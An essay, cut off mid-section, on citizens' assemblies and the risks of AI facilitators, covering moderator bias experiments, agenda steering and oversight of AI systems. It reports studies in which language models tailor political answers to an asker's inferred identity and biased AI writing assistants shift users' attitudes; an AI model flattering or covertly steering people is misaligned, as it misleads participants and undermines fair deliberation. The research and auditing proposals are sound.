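# What AI facilitators of citizen deliberation must avoid: lessons from citizens' assemblies

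## How citizens' assemblies work and what facilitators do in them

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who hear evidence on a public issue, discuss it over several sessions and vote on recommendations. Public authorities have used assemblies on abortion, same-sex marriage, urban planning and climate policy. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit institute that promotes the method, cites an OECD database of 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023. That figure includes smaller processes, such as citizens' juries and panels.

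A hundred strangers can rarely deliberate without help, so organisers hire facilitators, who run the discussion without taking part in it. AI systems can now do parts of that job, and judging how well they do them requires knowing what the job involves.

### One assembly from start to finish

Ireland's assembly on drug use, which met in 2023, shows the usual stages. The Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, set it up that February and wrote its remit, which was to recommend changes in law, policy and services that would reduce the harm illicit drugs do. The remit also fixed the size (99 members of the public and a chair), barred serving politicians and lobbyists, and required a report by the end of the year. People sent in submissions on the possible medical benefits of cannabis and psilocybin, but the members never deliberated on them because the subject lay outside the remit (Citizens' Assembly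 on Drugs Use, 2024).

Organisers then selected members by lot. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*, they posted invitations to 20,000 randomly selected households, and one person in each could register an interest. From those who did, the organisers picked 99 who together matched the country in age, gender and region, and broadly in class, ethnicity and disability. The assembly's report calls the match precise, which is true of age, gender and region. But the match doesn't show much about whether the members' opinions on drugs resembled the public's, or how people willing to give up six weekends differ from those who ignore the invitation. Some organisers add a quota for attitudes to make members' opinions more representative, as DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* notes.

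The learning stage took up much of the six weekends between April and October. Members heard 130 speakers, including judges, police, addiction counsellors, officials and people who had used drugs, and they questioned panels for more than 15 hours. They also visited treatment services. The assembly received almost 800 written or recorded submissions.

Between the presentations, members talked at round tables. The report gives a total of almost 250 hours of discussion over six weekends, which adds together the time of tables that talked simultaneously. A contractor, Quality Matters, supplied the facilitators and note-takers. The Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use's *Members' Area* lists themes from these discussions, with a caution that the themes "do not indicate that members agreed on a potential view", so a listed theme shows only that a table talked about it. This caution is easily lost when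 someone turns the notes into a report.

Citizens' assemblies differ in who drafts the recommendations. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ní Shúilleabháin (2026) describes the Irish approach, drawing on her time chairing the assembly on biodiversity loss in 2022 and 2023. The chair and the secretariat (a team of civil servants) review summaries of the sessions and draft recommendations, which the members discuss, refine and vote on. In the process described in DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*, small groups of members write the draft, the whole assembly reviews it, and the text goes back for several revisions, so the final wording is usually the members' own. Members can change the wording under both arrangements, but they have less influence when they edit someone else's draft than when they write their own.

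Voting rules also vary. The Irish assembly decided by a simple majority of those present and voting, whereas DemocracyNext advises requiring 75 to 80% support for a recommendation. The Irish Times' *Funding to residential drug treatment should increase as alternative to custody* (2023) reported that 36 members, almost half of those present, voted to legalise and regulate cannabis. They lost by one vote to a "health-led" response that included decriminalisation. The next day a member told the meeting that there seemed to have been some confusion about the voting process. Under a 75% rule neither option would have passed, and the assembly would have had to report that it was split.

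In January 2024 the assembly published its report, with 36 recommendations and the full voting record. Under the terms of reference, a parliamentary committee must consider the report and the government must respond to each recommendation, but the government does not have to accept any of them.

Local assemblies go through much the same steps with fewer people. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes one in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 residents chosen by lot spent three weekends considering how their county government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

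### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll shares many of these parts but produces a different result. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups with trained moderators, questions competing experts and politicians, and then answers a questionnaire again. Fishkin and Luskin, political scientists who have long worked on the method, define it by those two surveys. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the aim is to get past the surface impressions that ordinary polls pick up from people who have had little reason to study a question. The lab's national poll on reforming American democracy, *America in One Room*, examined what people would think about electoral reform if they could weigh it under good conditions.

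Participants in a deliberative poll do not have to agree with each other. They record their views on a private form and do not produce a group statement, meaning a text offered as the shared view of a group. The moderator therefore has no such text to slant and no reason to rush the group towards one. A poor moderator can still let one person dominate or hint that one answer is right, and any resulting change in opinion will appear in the second survey as if argument had produced it. Citizens' assemblies accept the added risks of a group statement because it gives governments worked-out proposals with reasons, which survey figures do not provide.

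### What facilitators do, and who else holds power

Facilitation has no settled definition. For *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025), researchers at Jigsaw, a Google incubator, interviewed 22 professional facilitators on six continents. Some saw themselves as the conductor of a conversation, others saw themselves as its referee, and others spoke of "holding" the group while it worked. But they agreed that most of the work is design, done before anyone enters the room: deciding what the process is for, what happens in which order, and when to split into small groups or bring everyone together.

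The table sets out the usual division of labour in an assembly. Details differ from country to country.

| Stage | The facilitator's tasks | Who else shapes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Remit and planning | Plans the sessions and exercises | The commissioning authority sets the question; the chair oversees the programme |
| Learning | Clarifies terms, helps members find gaps in the evidence and frame questions | Expert advisers guide the choice of evidence and speakers |
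| Small-group discussion | Shares out speaking time, asks people to clarify, handles conflict, sees that someone records what members say | The chair checks how members are spread across tables |
| Drafting | Summarises the discussion back to the group, helps members put proposals into words | The chair and secretariat may write the first draft |
| Voting | Explains the options and the procedure | The remit or the organisers fix the majority required |
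| Report | Helps members check the text against what they decided | The secretariat or contractor compiles it; the authority responds |

Facilitators told Beacock and Saltz that they sometimes add complications or play devil's advocate to stop a group from deciding too soon. They also rely on people letting go of old objections as the days pass. An AI facilitator with perfect recall may do harm here by bringing a group back to a quarrel its members had dropped.

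The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. In Ireland the prime minister nominates the chair, who is the sole judge of proceedings. No formal document sets out the chair's functions beyond the terms of reference. "A lot of power comes with the role", says Ní Shúilleabháin. She went to the country's largest agricultural show to invite farm groups to address her assembly, and she added a session on the rights of nature after members asked for one. Both decisions seem sensible, but they changed what members heard. The expert advisers hold similar power over the evidence. The commissioning authority chooses the question and funds the process, which is why DemocracyNext recommends that a separate organisation run it at arm's length and an independent group oversee it. Even with a flawless facilitator, human or machine, an assembly could reach a distorted result, because discussion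 at the tables cannot correct a loaded question or a one-sided panel of speakers.

### What AI could take over

Most recent proposals for AI in deliberation rely on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text. They then train it further, often on people's ratings of its output, until its answers are usually useful as well as plausible. One model can then summarise a discussion, translate it, rephrase a remark or draft a compromise. It does not follow fixed rules that a citizen could look up. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this lets a model handle whatever people write, but also makes its output opaque and unpredictable. Models can also state falsehoods fluently and reproduce biases from their training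 text.

"AI facilitator" is the general term for an AI system that does part of a facilitator's work. There are three kinds:

- An AI moderator manages live talk: turns, time, prompts and civility. Stanford's online deliberation platform has one.
- An AI mediator drafts a statement meant to win the group's agreement, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does.
- An AI summariser condenses many contributions into themes or a report.

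These roles cover only part of what AI might do in an assembly. McKinney, a researcher on democratic innovations, identifies eleven possible uses. AI could translate throughout the process. In planning, it could cluster the public's suggestions for the agenda. While members are learning, it could simplify briefing papers, suggest questions for speakers and answer members' own questions. During deliberation, it could facilitate discussion, measure its quality in real time, play devil's advocate, combine results from many discussion tables and generate consensus statements. Afterwards, it could explain the outcome to the public.

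On this map, the AI moderator corresponds to facilitation, and perhaps to the live measurement of quality when the measurements prompt an intervention. The AI mediator corresponds to consensus statements. The AI summariser corresponds to two tasks, clustering suggestions for the agenda and combining the tables' results. Simplifying a briefing paper belongs in a different category, because experts wrote the text and nobody will mistake the summary for the will of the citizens.

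### Why organisers want it

Citizens' assemblies are expensive to run. DemocracyNext gives budgets from $47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a large national one in France, and a significant part goes to compensating members and hiring skilled facilitators. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) puts the typical assembly at 50 to 200 people and says that even well-funded deliberative polls stop at a few hundred. It argues that if AI did the moderating and summarising, each extra participant would add only the cost of computing, which has been falling roughly tenfold a year for a given quality of output.

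The saving is real but more limited than it sounds, because an assembly that meets in person still has to pay for rooms, travel and its members' time. The large savings come from moving the discussion online. Deciding which of several thousand remarks belong to one theme, and which are too odd to mention, is a judgement, so Enríquez and colleagues seem too quick to maintain that none of this requires AI to make judgements on participants' behalf. They themselves acknowledge that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority viewpoints.

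Besides their cost, assemblies face an older difficulty, which Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democracies aim for participation by as many people as possible, equality among those who take part, and deliberation, meaning careful thought about the issue. Existing institutions tend to achieve two of these at the expense of the third. According to Tessler and colleagues, a mass vote is open and equal but doesn't require anyone to deliberate. An online forum can offer open discussion, but organised or loud participants easily dominate it. Assemblies and deliberative polls combine equality with deliberation but leave out nearly everyone.

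The trilemma is based on practice rather than proof, so cheap facilitation might weaken it. But if a million people each joined a well-run group of ten, their hundred thousand conversations would have to be summarized before any government could use them. The person or system that summarized them would gain much of the power that facilitators, note-takers and chairs now share.

Bias can also do more harm when the same AI model facilitates every table. A human facilitator who favours one side affects only one table, and the other tables limit the effect on the assembly as a whole. A bias in a shared model affects every table, so comparing the tables may not reveal it.

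People who run assemblies have had decades to learn how facilitation goes wrong. A facilitator can favour a side, or steer the agenda by controlling the question, the options or the order of votes. A group can appear to agree on something its members would not confirm if asked privately and specifically. Positions or reasons that few people hold can be left out of the record, and a helpful outsider can do the citizens' reasoning for them. Which of these failures should an AI facilitator be required to avoid, and do current systems avoid them?

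## Impartiality: what a facilitator may and may not do

An impartial facilitator takes no side on the question the group has to answer and holds everyone to fair rules of discussion. At a table discussing drug policy, the facilitator may interrupt a member who has talked for ten minutes, ask a silent member what she thinks, or stop an insult. They may not call decriminalisation the sensible option, nod whenever someone defends it, or let its supporters run over time.

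An impartial facilitator can still intervene. If two confident members talk for most of the hour and the facilitator does nothing, the group hears mainly what those two think. The facilitator may also give some members more help than others. A barrister can say more in two minutes than someone speaking in a second language, so a facilitator may give the second person more time, or an interpreter, without favouring that person's opinion. The help becomes partial if it depends on the opinion, for example if the facilitator tidies up one side's remarks but not the other's.

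### The professional standard

Members of the International Association of Facilitators promise "stewardship of process and impartiality toward content" under its *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics* (2004). They commit to minimizing their influence on the outcome, disclosing personal biases before taking a job, and seeking the group's conscious agreement to the process. The code's one exception allows a facilitator to offer information that the group needs and cannot otherwise get, after explaining the change of role.

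The code is less clear about whom a facilitator works for. It counts both the group and whoever hired the facilitator as clients, and expects the facilitator to reconcile them when they want different things. *A Credo for Facilitators*, a statement of practitioners' beliefs, gives the group "ultimate allegiance" whoever pays, and criticizes clients who want facilitation to legitimize "done deals". The credo's rule is better for a citizens' assembly, because the paying client is often the government whose policy is under discussion.

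The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* relies less on the facilitator's conscience. Like DemocracyNext, it recommends that an arm's-length team run the process, in some cases under a board whose members hold different viewpoints. It also recommends that participants rate the process anonymously, including the independence of the facilitation. These ratings would reveal bullying by a facilitator but probably not subtle steering, because people rarely notice a nudge that has influenced them.

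### How far a partial moderator can move a vote

The most direct evidence comes from *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013), which reports a 2007 experiment in a politics course at Yale. The 107 students made two decisions about their coursework by majority vote, and the results bound the whole class. One decision was between three short papers and one short paper plus a long one. The other was between a cumulative final exam and a midterm followed by a final on the remaining lectures. The students discussed each decision for 15 minutes in 24 groups of four to six, then voted by secret ballot. Nobody told them that they were in an experiment.

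Each group had a moderator, introduced as a graduate student. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned each moderator to stay neutral or to favour one of the options. The partial moderators read out three scripted statements, at the beginning, middle and end, and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. The statements were mild. For example, moderators who favoured the long paper said that coming up with ideas is the hardest part, so three papers on three topics might be more work than they looked. Some of the partial moderators said afterwards that the script had made them feel paralysed.

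The table gives the share of students who voted for the more popular option in each decision.

| Moderator's stance | Three short papers | Midterm plus final |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 83% (34 of 41) | 94% (46 of 49) |
| Favoured this option | 97% (33 of 34) | 97% (30 of 31) |
| Favoured the other option | 62.5% (20 of 32) | 74% (20 of 27) |

Moderators therefore shifted the first vote by about 14 points in one direction and 20.5 in the other. In the second vote, they lowered support for the popular option by almost 20 points when they opposed it. When they supported it, they raised support by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. At least part of the reason is that 94% already favoured the option under neutral moderators, so support could have risen by at most 6 points. The experiment can't show how much a moderator adds to an option that most people already like.

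The size of the effect is also uncertain, although three sizeable shifts, each in the direction the moderator favoured, are good evidence that the effect exists. The 95% confidence interval for the 20.5-point shift runs from just above zero to 41 points. That interval may be too narrow, because Spada and Vreeland treated each student as a separate case even though they assigned moderators to whole groups, whose members influence one another.

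The partial moderators in the Yale experiment both endorsed an option and argued for it, so nobody knows how much of the effect came from the arguments. This matters for AI because a system that never states a preference could still supply better arguments for one side.

Spada and Vreeland suspect that they underestimated how much moderators influence people outside universities, since their students understood the issue and the script restrained the moderators. At meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide city spending, Spada had seen moderators interrupt, shout, and warn that people who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects.

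A national exercise in the small island state of São Tomé and Príncipe provides similar evidence. The UN Development Programme organised a public deliberation there on the country's economic priorities. The organisers picked moderators at random from civil society leaders and officials, and gave some of them more than one group. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) used this arrangement to study the moderators' influence. Spada and Vreeland report that differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and that opinions moved towards the moderators' own preferences. However, the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the discussions, so the groups might have persuaded the moderators. Humphreys and colleagues think this unlikely, because the moderators would have had to be both very influential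 and very easily influenced.

A deliberative poll in Tanzania had the opposite result, with facilitators' earlier views not predicting where participants ended up. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 383 participants to facilitators for a discussion of what to do with newly discovered natural gas. They had told the facilitators to stay mostly passive, encourage people to speak and express no opinion. On a scale where 1 is the ordinary spread of public opinion, a one-unit difference in the facilitator's views was associated with a difference of 0.023 in the participants' views, with a standard error of 0.026. A small effect is therefore possible, but one as large as São Tomé's is very unlikely. Fishkin, one of the study's four authors, has an interest in the method's success, but the random assignment makes the result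 hard to dismiss.

The facilitators in Tanzania probably mattered so much less because they kept their opinions to themselves. Secret ballots can't be the whole explanation, because the Yale students also voted in secret. If keeping quiet did make the difference, what a facilitator does with an opinion is much more dangerous than having one.

A facilitator can guide a discussion actively without expressing a view on the issue. Spada and Vreeland cite an experiment by Farrar and colleagues that compared active moderators with passive ones, none of whom expressed such a view. It found no robust difference in participants' opinions on policy.

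### The objection that no facilitation is neutral

Many people who study mediation doubt that perfect neutrality is possible. When a facilitator calls on one person, others have to wait, and closing a topic leaves some points unmade. Members of the International Association of Facilitators accept in their code that "any action we take is an intervention that may affect the process".

The Yale experiment offers some evidence for this objection. Spada and Vreeland also imposed a strict speaking rule on some randomly chosen groups: everyone had to get a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice, and the moderator enforced time limits. In the discussion of written work, the rule raised the vote for the less popular option by about 17 points, nearly as much as having a moderator argue for it. The rule had no significant effect in the discussion of exams, perhaps because too few students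 held the minority position to benefit, or perhaps because the first result was partly luck. But if the 17-point effect is real, a rule about taking turns can move votes nearly as much as open advocacy, and we need a reason to let a facilitator use one and not the other.

The usual reply is that intervening so that everyone can speak is different from intervening to influence the answer. I think a narrower version of this claim still holds despite the Yale result.

 

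Supporters of either option could accept a rule of equal speaking turns before knowing who would gain from it. The rule changes votes only through arguments that members make themselves and others are free to reject. Advocacy puts the facilitator's authority behind one option, and supporters of the other have no reason to accept that. Impartiality in this sense limits a facilitator's reasons and methods, but impartial facilitation can still affect the result.

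This reply leaves a loophole, because an organiser who wants the less popular option to win can choose strict turns knowing that they help it, and defend the choice as fairness. Organisers can close most of the loophole by setting the rules of discussion before anyone knows how the members lean. When facilitators make decisions on the spot, they can ask themselves whether they would have done the same if the speaker had held the opposite opinion.

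### When a participant says something false

Suppose a member of an assembly on drug policy says that a treatment programme costs ten times as much as prison, when according to the briefing papers it costs half as much. If the facilitator doesn't correct the false figure, members may rely on it when they vote, but correcting it takes an argument away from one side.

The correction concerns the substance, so the distinction between procedure and answer doesn't immediately settle the case. But a fair procedure includes access to accurate evidence, which people on both sides need. The facilitator can therefore ask where the figure comes from, point the table to the page in the briefing, or send the question to one of the experts. If none of these is possible and the group needs the figure, the association's exception applies. The facilitator then announces a change of role and gives the figure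 without saying what it implies for the vote.

The facilitator also has to treat errors on the other side in the same way. Someone who corrects only the errors that favour prison is partial, even if every correction is true. Many claims are not open to correction. For example, "Decriminalisation would send teenagers the wrong message" combines a prediction with a value judgement, so a facilitator should let the members answer it.

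An AI moderator could check every factual claim at every table against the briefing papers in seconds, which no human facilitator can do. It could also make wrong corrections, or introduce bias through its choice of which remarks to check, even if every correction were accurate. Some members will distrust its corrections however good they are. In the experiment in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people saw a more accurate system as less biased, but their general trust in AI was more closely related to how biased they thought the system was (a correlation of 0.26, against 0.11 for accuracy). An AI moderator would therefore do better to show members the relevant passage from the briefing, so they can read it for themselves, than to announce that one of them is wrong.

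### Political slant in language models

Researchers keep finding political leanings in language models, most often to the left. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with recorded parliamentary votes. The models were left-leaning or centrist, with a clear bias against right-conservative parties.

Measurements of a model's political leaning depend heavily on how researchers ask. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families 300 versions of a political questionnaire, in 14 languages. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the scores considerably. An organiser who has tested a model only in English therefore knows little about how it will behave in a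 discussion held in Polish.

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77% of the questions. That figure fell to between 14 and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Newer models have since replaced these six and their figures may differ, but an organiser should test for the same effect. People at an assembly usually introduce themselves, so a model that adapts to them this strongly could lean left at one table and right at the next.

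None of this shows that a language model would facilitate unfairly. The three studies tested what models answer or predict about political questions, and the facilitators in Tanzania had political opinions too. A slanted questionnaire score is a good reason to test a model in the facilitator's role, but it does not replace that test.

Any such test needs a definition of neutrality. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), on Sweden's election that year, points out that there are several and that they can be incompatible. Neutrality could mean giving two sides equal space or giving them space in proportion to their support. A model can also be uneven in what it agrees to do, for example by writing a policy discussion but refusing to write a short persuasive post. In an assembly, such a refusal would hurt members who needed help putting a blunt opinion into words.

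### Writing help that changes opinions

An AI's slant matters more if it changes people's own views, and there is evidence that this happens when AI helps them write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about public issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*), using a deliberately biased autocomplete tool. In a survey afterwards, their own attitudes had moved towards the tool's position. Warning them beforehand or telling them about the bias afterwards didn't reduce the shift.

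That casts doubt on one of Spada and Vreeland's recommendations, to tell participants that a moderator may influence them. But warnings do work in some settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a version of ChatGPT instructed to argue for the view most economists hold. It was less persuasive with people who had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. The warning may have worked because people could see that the chatbot was arguing with them, whereas a suggested ending to one's own sentence doesn't look like an argument. If that's right, a notice about possible bias would protect people more from an AI that debates them than from one that drafts their text.

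People also tend to leave such drafts unedited. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political propositions, and an AI model turned each opinion into a paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected what they thought. They changed it only 23% of the time, and usually very little. This could mean that most of the drafts were accurate or that people let small distortions pass, so an AI mediator can't treat the absence of edits as proof that its draft is faithful.

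### One model at every table

Suppose an assembly has 20 tables, and each facilitator's bias raises or lowers support for a proposal at that table. If the biases are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, much of the bias cancels out across tables. The typical bias in the assembly's overall result is then 5/√20, or about 1.1 points.

If a single AI model with a bias of 5 points runs all 20 tables, the overall result keeps the full 5 points. That is about five votes in an assembly of 99 people, and in Ireland the proposal to legalise cannabis lost by one vote. With 1,000 tables, independent biases of that size would average out to about 0.16 points, but the shared bias would still be 5.

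The example somewhat understates the bias from human facilitators because it treats their biases as independent. One contractor often trains all of them, and the job may attract people with similar politics. If their biases have a correlation of 0.2, the typical bias in the overall result is 5 × √(0.2 + 0.8/20), or about 2.4 points, and adding more tables cannot reduce it below 2.2. A bias of 2.4 points is about half the shared model's bias but about twice what the simple calculation gives.

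Spada and Vreeland recommend assigning moderators at random, partly so that their biases offset each other. Random assignment can't do this when the same AI model moderates every table. Using models from several companies would help only if their biases differed, but all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left by default. A model that adapts to the people it is talking with could also push each table towards the opinion most common there. These pushes might cancel out in the overall result while making it harder for dissenters at every table.

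One advantage of a shared model is that organisers can measure its bias before an assembly starts by running it through the same discussion a thousand times, which they couldn't do with 20 human facilitators.

### Who can check the facilitator

A human facilitator takes instructions from the organiser, but several parties shape an AI facilitator's behaviour. The company that develops the model trains it, and the platform's vendor or the organiser then writes standing instructions for the job, which participants don't normally see. An update can change either the training or the instructions. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, objects that private companies end up deciding which voices to bring forward and how to frame trade-offs, without any democratic mandate.

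The easiest remedy is to publish the AI facilitator's standing instructions. The OECD already expects organisers to publish the design of the process and all materials, and the instructions are plainly part of both. Organisers should also name the exact version of the model and keep it unchanged until the assembly ends. Outsiders can then see what the organiser wanted the system to do, though they still need other evidence of what it did.

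A full log of an AI facilitator's prompts, interruptions and drafts would let a reviewer count how often it challenged each side. Publishing the whole log would conflict with the OECD principle that small-group discussions should be private, because members speak less freely if they expect strangers to read every word. A reasonable compromise is for an independent reviewer to read the logs in confidence and publish the counts.

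Before the assembly, organisers can test the AI facilitator by swapping speakers' positions. They take the transcript of a realistic discussion and write a second version in which the speakers exchange opinions but keep their manners, talking time and quality of argument. They then run the facilitator on both versions and compare how often it interrupts, asks for evidence or softens someone's wording. Because the output varies from run to run, they would need roughly 1,600 runs of each version to detect reliably that a system challenges one side 50% of the time and the other 45%, which is feasible for software. Following Törnberg and Schimmel, the test should also vary how the speakers describe themselves, and following Chatterjee, it should cover every language the assembly will use. The evidence on a real issue seldom divides evenly, so the two versions can rarely be perfect mirror images,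 and people from both sides should check that they are fair.

Someone independent has to judge the results. The OECD's guidelines on evaluation call for evaluators who are independent of both the authority and the organiser and have no stake in the outcome. For an AI facilitator, the oversight group also needs access to the logs, a member who can interpret them, and the power to switch the system off. Enríquez and colleagues rule out technology that pressures citizens to reach particular conclusions, but without this access nobody can tell whether a system meets that condition.

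Members also need a way to complain. Someone who believes the system cut them off or misstated their view should be able to reach a human during the session and have the record corrected before the vote. A ruling that comes after the government has acted, as happened with a British consultation on nuclear power, is too late to help them.

The law requires little of this. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties such as record-keeping and human oversight for systems on a high-risk list. The list includes AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. A citizens' assembly is neither, so an AI facilitator would normally fall outside that entry. The case is less clear when an assembly leads to a referendum, as Ireland's did on abortion, but a system meant to run a discussion among 99 people still differs from one meant to sway voters.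 These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

Weinberg points out that there is no international standard or certification for AI in deliberation. The public body's contract with the vendor is therefore the main way to secure access to logs, advance testing and a fixed version of the model. Weinberg finds that public bodies routinely waive their audit rights or use them poorly.

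## Agenda steering

A facilitator can determine a group's decision without hinting at the right answer, by controlling what the group discusses and how it votes. *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums* (Lang, 2008) describes three ways to do this. A public body can keep a problem off the agenda. It can include the problem but leave out some of the solutions, for example by asking residents to close a budget gap with spending cuts without giving them the option of higher taxes. Or it can choose a decision method that favours one result.

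Agenda steering means shaping the outcome by controlling the question, the evidence, the options, the wording of drafts, or the order and bundling of votes, when participants can't see this or can't contest it. That last condition separates steering from legitimate scoping, which is necessary because no assembly can discuss everything. Lang warns against assuming that limits are biased. A narrow remit can be fair if the authority sets it openly.

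In *Draft Ballot Paper 9*, the organisers of Ireland's 2023 Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use stated that medicinal cannabis and psilocybin were excluded and asked members whether to pass the public's submissions on these subjects to a parliamentary committee. The limit restricted what the assembly could recommend, but it was not steering, because anyone could see it and criticise parliament for it. The staff would have been steering if they had quietly thrown the submissions away.

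Officials can steer an agenda unintentionally. An official who forgets an option in a hurry narrows the choice as much as one who omits it on purpose, and outsiders can rarely prove which happened. But they can find out what participants saw and what participants had the power to change.

### The question

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020. The prime minister asked 150 citizens chosen by lot for measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". A governance committee planned the work. Its co-chairs headed the think tank Terra Nova and the European Climate Foundation, according to CESE, the state advisory council that hosted the convention.

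The committee divided the work into five themes: housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), which draws on observations by some 30 researchers, reports that these themes focused on energy use and largely left out energy supply, including the future of nuclear power. Members could see the five themes, but contesting them was harder because the organisers assigned each member to one theme by lot, and no theme included nuclear power.

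Members did change the agenda on the carbon tax, whose planned increase had helped set off the Yellow Vest protests in 2018. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the tax. Three weeks later, a few members angrily interrupted a panel of economists, saying they weren't there to make up for the government's failures on the tax. Nobody raised the subject again. At the last session, 57% backed a five-year moratorium before any discussion of an increase.

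Giraudet and colleagues treat the episode as evidence that members were independent of the organisers. But it also shows that a few members could remove an option without a vote, even though most respondents had recently supported it. The majority may have changed its mind, or it may just have stopped hearing the case for the tax. A show of hands at the time would have settled whether the whole convention wanted to drop the subject.

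People who design climate assemblies disagree about how broad the question should be. *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies* (2024) draws on interviews with 14 people who had organised, commissioned, advised or studied them. Those who want an assembly to help a willing government tend to favour a narrow question. Finland's assembly assessed 14 proposals, all written by the government, so it had time to examine each one. A government also finds it harder to ignore one recommendation out of ten than one out of a hundred. The British climate assembly covered so much that it split its members into subgroups, and officials then doubted that the recommendations represented the whole assembly.

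Those who see the government as part of the problem prefer an open question, because a government can use a narrow one to exclude the answers it least wants. Members of the French assembly used their freedom to propose making ecocide (severe damage to the environment) a crime, which went beyond what the prime minister had asked for. Only two of the 14 interviewees leaned mainly towards this view, so the interviews are weak evidence of how many practitioners hold it.

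An open remit may leave more room for steering than a narrow one, though neither amounts to steering in itself. A narrow question appears on the invitation, where journalists and opponents can attack it. With an open question, somebody has to cut hundreds of suggestions down to a workable programme after the process has begun, and those choices attract much less attention. The French convention's website received about 3,400 contributions from the public, and the members barely used them.

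### The evidence

In February 2007 the High Court ruled that the British government had not consulted properly before backing new nuclear power stations. That May the government began a new consultation, "Talking Energy", with a preliminary view that companies should be allowed to build them. The research firm Opinion Leader ran public discussions for the consultation in nine places on a single day in September. Greenpeace complained to the research industry's professional body that the handouts, slides and videos were misleading and designed to achieve a desired outcome.

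The Market Research Standards Board found that Opinion Leader had broken one rule, which requires researchers to take reasonable steps to avoid leading people towards a particular answer. Environmental groups, the nuclear industry and others had commented on drafts of the written materials but never saw the final versions. The government department that commissioned the work reviewed the last round of comments and decided how to respond. Opinion Leader then approved the changes without seeing all the comments. The firm kept no record of who had changed what and why, and it did not review the finished materials as a whole.

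The board judged that some of the information was inaccurate, misleading or imbalanced, and that this created "a material risk" of leading participants. It said the breach was not minor or trivial, but acknowledged that there were no guidelines for preparing materials in this kind of research. Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach* reported the government's reply that the board had rejected four of Greenpeace's five complaints and that the events were one part of a much larger consultation. The firm did not accept the ruling, and the government kept its policy.

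The board examined how the firm prepared the materials, so its finding doesn't show that the materials changed anyone's mind. To find out, the organisers would have had to give some groups different materials and compare the results. But participants had no way of knowing that a department with a declared preference had controlled the last revisions, so they could not contest those changes.

Experts can also influence a discussion by what they choose to talk about. In the Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018, which considered abortion among other issues, this influence seems to have been limited. Political scientists transcribed over 380,000 words from its public sessions and used software to identify the topics in 64 expert presentations and 24 question-and-answer sessions. Topics that experts raised tended to come up again in the questions and answers afterwards, especially when a speaker concentrated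 on one topic, but they did not completely dominate the discussion. Participants reacted less strongly to presentations by women.

This counts against the idea that members simply follow the experts' lead. But the software detected topics, not opinions, so the figures can't show whether the experts persuaded anyone. The researchers had no recordings of the table discussions. The sessions they analysed included the experts' answers, so some of the overlap may come from experts returning to their own subjects. Transcripts also can't show how inviting other speakers would have changed the discussion.

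Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?* reviews 92 empirical studies and finds that experts influence recommendations, but that design and context determine whether they have too much influence. The danger is greatest when time is short, the subject is technical, or the organisers don't explain how they chose the speakers. The French convention had some of these problems. Members asked several times for particular experts without success, and experts on the same panel spoke in turn but couldn't challenge each other's evidence.

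The usual remedy is a balanced advisory board that helps choose speakers and reviews their presentations in advance. Elstub and Khoban, in *Citizens’ assemblies*, consider such a board essential but not sufficient, because it can reproduce existing power relationships. In Britain, even a varied group of reviewers could do little when the department made the final decisions.

### The list of options

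In 2004, British Columbia asked 160 citizens chosen by lot whether the province needed a new electoral system. They narrowed the alternatives to two, the single transferable vote (STV) and a mixed member proportional system (MMP). Under STV, voters rank candidates in districts that each elect several members. MMP keeps single-member districts and adds members from party lists to bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of the vote.

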